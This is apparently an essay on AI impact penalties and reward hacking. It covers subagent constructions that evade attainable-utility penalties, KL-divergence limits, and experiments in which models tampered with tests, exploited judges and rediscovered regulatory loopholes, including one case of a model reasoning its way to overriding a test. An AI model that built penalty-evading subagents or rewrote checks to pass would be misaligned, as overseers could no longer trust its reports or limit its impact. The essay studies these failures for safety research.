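Armstrong thinks an intelligent subagent can satisfy many conditions at the same time, for example by promising to deliver each auxiliary goal on request at exactly the old level. One commenter gave a simpler method for a single goal, which is to build a subagent slightly worse at it than the robot. The robot's best option is then still to pursue the goal itself, so its AU doesn't change. Any agent that does something useful will probably incur some penalty, so the subagent only has to make the total smaller than it would otherwise be.

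Turner noted that Armstrong had extended the usual model by letting the robot give the subagent orders and write programs for it that depend on the history of events as well as on the current state. Gurkenglas objected that a program that responds to whether the robot is pursuing the auxiliary goal risks being circular, because the best way to pursue the goal depends on what the subagent does. Armstrong's fix is for the robot and subagent to agree on a simple signal. If the subagent gets out of the way whenever the robot starts to move, moving towards the red button is always the robot's best policy for that goal, and neither machine has to work out anything else.

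The argument shows that an agent with the right materials and enough skill can evade the penalty, but not how likely a trained agent is to find the plan. Still, Armstrong found these plans by hand, so it would be rash to assume a much more capable agent would miss them.

### Does the primary reward remove the motive?

Turner thought that his repaired penalty, which uses the primary reward R as its gauge, would remove most of the agent's reason to build a subagent. A subagent that keeps the agent's AU for R at its old level also prevents the agent from doing better at R. If the subagent instead pursues R for the agent, the agent's AU for R rises, because the agent can stand aside and collect the reward. Turner still thought the agent might build a subagent to smooth out small changes in AU that would otherwise add to its penalty, and he counted the incentive to commit to inaction as soon as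 possible among the main remaining problems.

Armstrong answered with a plan that another commenter, Ofer, had found first. The plan exploits the comparison with a single step of inaction. Suppose the subagent takes 10 turns to build and then needs 5 turns to earn a reward of 1. The agent programs the subagent to keep both of them idle for one turn before starting if the agent finishes building it on turn 10, but to start at once if the agent finishes on turn 11.

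| What the agent does | Subagent finished | Idle turns | Reward arrives | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds without a break | Turn 10 | 1 | Turn 16 | 0.185 |
| Pauses for one turn | Turn 11 | 0 | Turn 16 | 0.185 |

At each turn of the work, the agent can expect the same amount of R whether it carries on or pauses, so the penalty is zero. After activation it does nothing, and the penalty is zero again. The evasion takes one extra turn, which lowers the plan's value from 0.206 to 0.185.

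Turner's final formula divides by what the agent would lose by waiting, which complicates the plan to build a subagent. If building and waiting are equally good for R and no other action is better, the denominator is zero and his rule has the agent wait. But if some other action is slightly better than both, the denominator is positive while the numerator is still zero, so the agent can build the subagent without penalty.

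Armstrong later added that the fundamental issue is the agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, because each restriction changes what "acting optimally from here" means. He considered a subagent only the clearest example. Turner basically agreed and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive. He admitted that none of his other improvements had solved the problem, which he took as some, but not strong, evidence that it was harder than the rest.

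### A theorem about agents that create agents

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a theorem about agents that can create other agents. In its model, an assistant and a human interact for T rounds, and in each round the assistant can act, ask for approval and wait, or switch itself off. One possible action is "spawn", which starts a new process with whatever code, weights or prompt the assistant specifies. The theorem bounds the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or incurs an impact penalty.

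Armstrong's subagent is dangerous because it doesn't share its builder's restrictions. Nayebi excludes this by assumption, defining "spawn" so that every new agent inherits all five of the original's objectives, including the impact penalty. The theorem therefore shows only that the assistant can't use "spawn" to get an unrestricted subagent. It leaves open whether the assistant has an incentive to build one another way. Assembling a helper through a series of ordinary actions, or setting a boulder rolling, wouldn't count as spawning. The assistant would still have to ask for approval at each step, but the human would need to notice what the steps added up to.

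The penalty itself also differs from AUP in ways that matter here. For auxiliary scores u₁ to uₖ, each between 0 and 1, it is:

```
P = average over i of  | expected uᵢ(state now) − expected uᵢ(state after this round) |
```

Each u scores a state of the world, for example with a 1 if the off-switch works and a 0 if it doesn't. The score doesn't have to depend on what the agent could achieve by acting optimally, and when it doesn't, the agent can't lower the penalty merely by restricting its own future options. It can do so if the designers choose scores that measure what the agent can reach, which the paper permits. With scores for features of the world, the penalty resembles twenty billion questions and limits the agent's conduct from the start.

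Nayebi also defines the no-op as an action that leaves the world exactly as it is. So an assistant incurs a penalty if it waits while its subagent changes the measured features, whereas under AUP's one-step baseline it wouldn't. But it also incurs a penalty when anyone else changes those features, which gives it a reason to interfere.

The guarantee needs large gaps between the weights of the objectives, so that no later reward can make up for a violation now. Each gap must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes all the weights. At γ = 0.9, as in the gridworld above, that is 18 times the total, which no choice of weights can satisfy. According to the paper, the condition can be met only if γ is below 1/3, and it proposes clipping the rewards when γ is higher.

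Even a limit of 1/3 on the discount factor γ looks too high. The impact penalty has the smallest weight of the four safety objectives, so the four weights add up to more than four times its weight. Its gap can't be larger than its weight, so the condition requires 8γ/(1 − γ) to be less than 1, and γ must therefore be below 1/9. At γ = 1/9, a reward two rounds away counts for about 1% of its value. The bound on failure also weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. With γ at 0.3, which the paper's limit allows, the bound for ten rounds multiplies the learning and planning errors by about 73,000, not counting a further factor that depends on the gaps.

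Nayebi's last result is about agents whose inherited objectives someone has overwritten. It shows that no procedure can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. For any computer program, he constructs an agent that stays idle unless the program halts, and then takes one catastrophic action. A procedure that could judge all such agents would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Checking an agent over a fixed number of steps is feasible, but a subagent can be programmed to wait until the check is over.

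## Penalties on distance from a reference policy

Researchers have tried AUP and relative reachability mainly in gridworlds and simple games. Developers of language models use a different penalty, which grows as the trained model's behaviour departs from that of a reference policy, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this penalty as the most common way to keep a learned reward accurate during training. They add that some developers have recently dropped it for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer, because it slows learning and may not improve the result.

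### What KL divergence measures

For any prompt, a language model gives each possible output a probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares these probabilities with the reference's, and developers subtract it from the reward with a weight λ:

```
KL = sum over outputs y of   policy(y) · ln( policy(y) / reference(y) )

score = average reward − λ · KL
```

The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. Its unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms.

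An impact penalty needs auxiliary goals, a no-op and a prediction of what will happen next. KL divergence takes little compute because it needs only the probabilities that the model and the reference already produce. But it measures how unusual the model's behaviour is for the reference, not the effects of that behaviour. In each row of this table, the model makes one change and otherwise keeps the reference's relative probabilities.

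| Change in the model's outputs | KL divergence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opens every reply with a greeting that the reference uses 1% of the time | 4.61 nats | Trivial |
| Answers correctly 60% of the time instead of 30% | 0.19 nats | Useful |
| Gives a medicine's dose in grams instead of milligrams 5% of the time instead of 1% | 0.04 nats | Possibly fatal |

The greeting's penalty is more than a hundred times that of the dosage errors. If developers raise λ to discourage the errors, they discourage correct answers more than the errors. An impact penalty that worked as intended would rank these rows differently.

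The penalty also discourages an agent from correcting the reference policy's faults. If the reference robot in the vase example always walked through the vase, a KL penalty would discourage a detour around it.

### Rare outputs with enormous scores

Suppose the reference produces a certain string of nonsense once in a million times. A reward model, which is a network trained to predict what people prefer, gives it a score of 1,000,000 by mistake and scores everything else at 0. If the trained model produces the nonsense 1% of the time, the divergence is:

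```
0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.000001)  +  0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.999999)

≈  0.092 − 0.010  =  0.082 nats
```

The average reward rises by about 10,000. By a standard result, the best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each output by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. To hold the nonsense to 1% of outputs, the developers therefore need a weight λ of about 108,000. At that weight, the model learns almost nothing. If one answer deserves 10 points more than another, training raises its relative probability by only about 0.01%.

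Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call the general problem "catastrophic Goodhart" and say that KL regularisation "does not mitigate heavy-tailed reward misspecification". A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than in any exponential distribution. Their theorem is that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any limit on KL divergence, however small, and any target for the average reward, however high, some policy meets the target within the limit and is no better for people than the reference.

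To see why, let q be the share of the reference's outputs that score above some threshold t. A policy that produces these outputs with probability p has a divergence of at most about p · ln(1/q), and the outputs add at least p · t to its average reward. In the table, q is assumed to be 1/t², and p is chosen to keep the divergence below 0.1 nats.

| Threshold t | Share of the reference's outputs above t | Share of the new policy's outputs | Average reward from them, at least |
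|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.54% | 54 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 0.36% | 3,600 |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion billion | 0.24% | 2.4 million |

The reward keeps growing because t grows much faster than ln(1/q). If the share above t fell exponentially, as e^−t, the same calculation would give 0.1 in every row. In the last row, the policy differs from the reference in only 0.24% of its outputs, so its true value can hardly have changed unless those outputs are extraordinarily good or bad.

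The theorem assumes that scores have no upper limit, that errors have a heavy tail, and that extreme errors don't coincide with real quality. It doesn't show that any particular reward model meets these conditions, or that training would find the policy. If an output has a one in a billion billion chance of being sampled, a model that learns from a billion samples will almost certainly never produce it and receive the enormous score.

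But moderate selection can already be harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a bounded goal and a measure whose error follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution. They find that even with a correlation of 0.99 between goal and measure, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. A policy that reproduces only the top 14% of the reference's outputs has a divergence of ln(1/0.14), or about 2 nats, which is less than half the divergence of the harmless greeting.

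### A reference that imitates a careful person

Michael Cohen and colleagues argued in 2024 that a KL penalty can also fail when the reference policy only predicts what an entirely trustworthy person would do, because a good predictor is uncertain in new situations.

Suppose the predictor has learned from a careful person's behaviour and gives a weight to each of several explanations of it. One explanation, with a weight of 1 in 1,000, differs from the others only in situations that have never arisen, where it predicts that the person will do whatever earns the most reward. The training data can't count against this explanation, because it has made no wrong predictions.

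After something unprecedented happens, the trained model starts to act as that explanation predicts. The predictor assigns any sequence of actions at least 1/1,000 of the probability that the explanation assigns it, so the total divergence is at most ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, however long the model continues. Over 1,000 actions, that is at most 0.007 nats per action. The penalty stays this small even though the careful person would never have behaved this way, because it depends on the probabilities the predictor assigns to the person's actions, not on what the person would actually do.

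A sufficiently capable model could even cause an unprecedented event to create this uncertainty. One remedy is to judge each action by the lowest probability that any plausible explanation gives it, and to have the model ask for help when the explanations disagree. Uncertainty then restricts the model rather than giving it more freedom, but the model might have to ask for help very often.

### Scores between 0 and 1

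Developers can avoid the heavy-tailed problem by limiting the scores. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check called a verifier gives each output a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If the string of nonsense scores 1 instead of a million and everything else scores 0, then at λ = 0.5 the best policy produces it about seven times in a million, compared with once in a million for the reference policy.

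A limit on scores doesn't make the verifier right. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what a KL penalty then guarantees. They call an output a hack if the verifier accepts it although it is wrong. Under idealised training that starts at the reference, they prove:

```
KL  ≤  (1 − share of the reference's outputs that the verifier accepts) / λ

change in the share of hacks  ≤  √(KL / 2)
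```

If the verifier accepts half of the reference's outputs, the bounds are as follows.

| λ | Largest possible KL divergence | Largest possible rise in hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 nats | No limit |
| 1 | 0.5 nats | 50 percentage points |
| 10 | 0.05 nats | 16 percentage points |
| 100 | 0.005 nats | 5 percentage points |

The same inequality limits the change in the probability of any fixed set of outputs, including the correct ones. If developers choose λ = 100 to keep hacks from rising by more than 5 points, correct answers can't rise by more than 5 points either. Moya and colleagues conclude that the penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference policy, but not the direction it moves in.

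The penalty can undo progress. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers to a question, one right and one wrong, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Both answers earn the same reward, so if the model has reached 80% right answers, only the penalty still affects training, and it pulls the model back towards 50%.

Moya and colleagues prove that no other rule can guarantee a better result using only the verifier's verdicts and the model's own behaviour. Their proof considers what would happen if the right and wrong answers were swapped. The verifier would accept the same outputs, and the training record would be identical. A rule that responds to this record must therefore do the same thing in both cases, so if it makes the wrong answer rarer in one, it makes the right answer rarer in the other. A penalty may still work on a particular task, as several experiments show, but guaranteeing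 a better result requires further information about which answers are correct.

### Loopholes in ordinary language

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties in SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulatory settings. For 32 of them, the researchers took a real regulation and removed the amendments that authorities later made to close loopholes. They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available language model, to propose plans that scored well under the original rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. A second language model simulated each plan's consequences and scored them. Whenever the trained model found a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it and continued training. By the end, the trained model had rediscovered on average 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments closed.

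The scoring rules included deductions for bad outcomes, such as losing an account. The researchers multiplied these deductions by factors from 0 to 20. With larger deductions, the model took longer to find its first loophole, but it eventually found about the same share of the loopholes.

The scoring probably explains much of this. A plan loses points only if a listed bad outcome occurs. Plans that stay within the letter of the rules often avoid all of these outcomes, and then making the deductions twenty times larger doesn't change their scores. The researchers also converted each score into a rank within a group of plans, so even a very large deduction could do little more than put a plan last. The experiment is therefore a better test of blind spots in the list of outcomes than of heavy penalties in general.

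In three of the settings, Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at five weights from 0.001 to 0.5. The model rediscovered 67% to 73% of the loopholes with the penalty and 70% without it. The share in each setting changed in steps of 10 percentage points, so a 3-point difference in the average across the three settings is a single loophole. Making the model's sampling less random had the largest effect, but it lowered the share only to 57%.

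Another of their results may explain why the KL penalty made no difference. When the researchers drew many plans from the model before any reinforcement learning, those plans already covered 54% of the loopholes in the 32 settings. That model is the reference for the penalty, so using the loopholes required little departure from it. A loophole plan can be a paragraph of ordinary administrative prose, not much less probable under the reference model than an honest plan.

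The measure in these experiments counts a loophole as soon as the model finds it once, so a penalty that made the model exploit loopholes half as often could leave the result unchanged. A language model produced the world and the scores, and another automated judge decided which loopholes counted as rediscovered, although it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 cases. Liu and colleagues ask readers to interpret their negative results only as evidence that standard training penalties were insufficient in this set-up.

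### Exploits that look strange

KL penalties work better against exploits that the reference policy would rarely produce. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In one version, a fixed rule rewarded the right answer and the right format. In the other, a small language model scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved after training, with the models identified by their number of parameters.

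| Training | Rule, 0.5 billion | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the larger model almost entirely stopped solving the judge's problems, but with a KL penalty it solved more than half. Models fooled the judge with many brackets and invented formatting tags, which are improbable under the reference policy. Under the fixed rule, where there was less to exploit, the KL penalty mostly hindered learning.

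Gradient regularisation did best in all four columns. It penalises the squared length of the reward's gradient, which measures how quickly the average reward changes when training adjusts the model's parameters slightly:

```
score = average reward − λ · (length of the gradient)²
```

This favours flat regions, where small changes to the model make little difference to its reward. The argument assumes that similar answers have similar true value, so if a judge scores two nearly identical answers very differently, at least one score must be wrong. Ackermann and colleagues prove that a reward model's extra error is at least proportional to how often the policy produces such pairs, and that such pairs are rare at a sufficiently flat maximum. In their runs, the gradient grew as the model began to exploit the judge.

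The proofs assume continuous actions with normally distributed noise, but text is discrete. Similar mathematical answers also may not have similar value, since changing one digit can make an answer wrong. The experiments suggest that the method works beyond the conditions of the proofs, but they don't show how far.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularisation can fail because the reward can be wrong even in a flat region. Moya and colleagues give the extreme case of a verifier that accepts everything. The reward is then 1 whatever the model does, so the gradient is zero and the penalty has no effect on wrong answers. The loopholes in SocioHack may be partly like this, because a plan that exploits a gap in the rules should score about as well after someone rewords it.

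Ackermann and colleagues also tried replacing the reference with the current model at regular intervals. Like a stepwise baseline, this turns every change so far into the new default. They calculate that after i replacements, the best policy is the same as under a single penalty of weight λ/i, so in theory resetting only weakens the penalty gradually. In practice, resetting did better than any fixed weight they tried. On a summarising task, a model with a billion parameters beat the human-written summaries 78% of the time with resets and 62% without. They attribute the difference to training reaching flatter regions when it continues for a while after each reset.

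### Tampering that a file comparison can catch

A penalty did work well in an experiment where the researchers could detect the forbidden act exactly. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine several numbers to reach a target. The model returned two files, its answer and the test that checked it. It could pass by solving the puzzle, rewriting the test or changing the target. The researchers rewarded it for passing and separately recorded whether it had solved the original puzzle.

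The researchers first trained the models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, which had cheated in 1.2% of them. Reinforcement learning then made cheating much more common, and one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up tampering in 96% of its answers. The researchers repeated its training with a deduction for tampering.

| Deduction | Reward for tampering | An honest attempt pays better if its chance of success is above |
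|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Never |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 25% |

All three deductions brought tampering below 20%, and larger ones worked better. The model also kept improving at the puzzles. In every row, tampering on a puzzle the model can't solve still earns more than failing, which may explain why some tampering remained. Instructions not to tamper also reduced it, but they made the model worse at the task, and the stricter wording reduced its success rate to zero. Removing the cheating examples before training worked best. The model then hardly ever tampered and solved about 78% of the puzzles.

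The deduction also affected the model's behaviour on tasks it hadn't trained on. Khalifa and colleagues tested the model on two collections of programming problems and counted how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests relied on cheating.

| Programming problems | Cheating with no deduction | Cheating with the largest deduction |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 38% | 15% |
| LeetCode | 14% | 3% |

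On these problems, the model cheated by copying the expected answers into its program instead of rewriting the tests. A penalty for one kind of cheating therefore reduced a different kind, whereas a model that simply looked for whatever the penalty missed would have cheated just as much in the new way. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one model, and a second language model decided what counted as cheating. The 15% rate on HumanEval is also still five times the rate before any of this training.

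The puzzle is an unusually easy case for a penalty. A model that doesn't solve it can pass only by altering a file, and comparing the files before and after detects every alteration. In terms of the margin condition, every harmful plan therefore has a substantial penalty, and the useful plan, which is to solve the puzzle honestly, has none. Liu and colleagues had no equivalent test for a loophole, because the plans they wanted to prevent complied with every rule they had written down.

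Moya and colleagues reach a similar result by checking answers directly. They trained a small model to replace a sequence of digits, using a verifier that checked only the last two. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers used true labels for the accepted answers to push training away from hacks, 97.2% of the answers were correct. With labels for only a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct.

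These labels, like the file comparison, contain information about which outputs are wrong. A KL penalty measures only how unusual outputs are, so it works only if the wrong outputs are also unusual. This was true of the judge's brackets but not of the regulatory loopholes.

### Do trained models pursue reward?

Most arguments about impact penalties assume an agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan. Turner himself later objected to applying this assumption to trained networks. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that a network need not end up with reward as its goal. If so, the network may never search for a clever plan that scores well on R − λP.

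The usual reply is that training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, so it can select for harmful plans with low penalties even if the network has no goals and doesn't represent the reward or the penalty.

*Countdown-Code* gives some support to both Turner's account and the reply. All eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without the imitation stage could have earned full reward by tampering, but only two learned to, while the other six got better at the puzzles. This fits Turner's account, since an exploit can't earn reward until a model tries it. The results with the imitation stage fit the reply's prediction. After the models had imitated a few cheating examples, training made tampering the usual behaviour in some that had not learned to tamper before, and two of these stopped using correct methods they already had.

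Moya and colleagues describe this selection without assuming that the model has goals. In their simplest example, the model has one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer. Hacks gain on correct answers whenever they are already more common, because training reinforces each answer in proportion to how often the model gives it. In a larger simulation, they varied the initial share of accepted answers that were hacks. Correctness rose along with the reward at 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%. The reward function was the same each time, so it doesn't by itself determine what a model learns.

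Another result from Khalifa and colleagues is harder to explain if the models were pursuing reward. During training, they included a sentence in two models' prompts describing a loophole in the test and how to use it, and the models tampered nearly every time. When they removed the sentence, tampering almost disappeared, although it would still have passed the test. The models had apparently learned to tamper when the prompt described the loophole, rather than to pass the test by any means.

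Turner's objection therefore weakens predictions about trained networks when they are based only on which policy is optimal. The policies in the theorem about heavy tails may exist without training coming near them, and so may an elaborate subagent that keeps every auxiliary AU constant. The objection is less reassuring about harmful plans that a model already produces occasionally. If such a plan scores well and has a low penalty, training can make it common, and in *Countdown-Code* 1.2% of the examples was enough for this to happen.

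Language models can also search within a single answer. In one example that Khalifa and colleagues reproduce, the prompt specifies that only a passing test will earn a reward. The model tries several sums, finds none that works, and reasons that it can guarantee a pass by overriding the test. Whatever goals it acquired in training, the model is searching here for a way to satisfy the measure, and a model that reasons like this could find an exploit that never came up in training.
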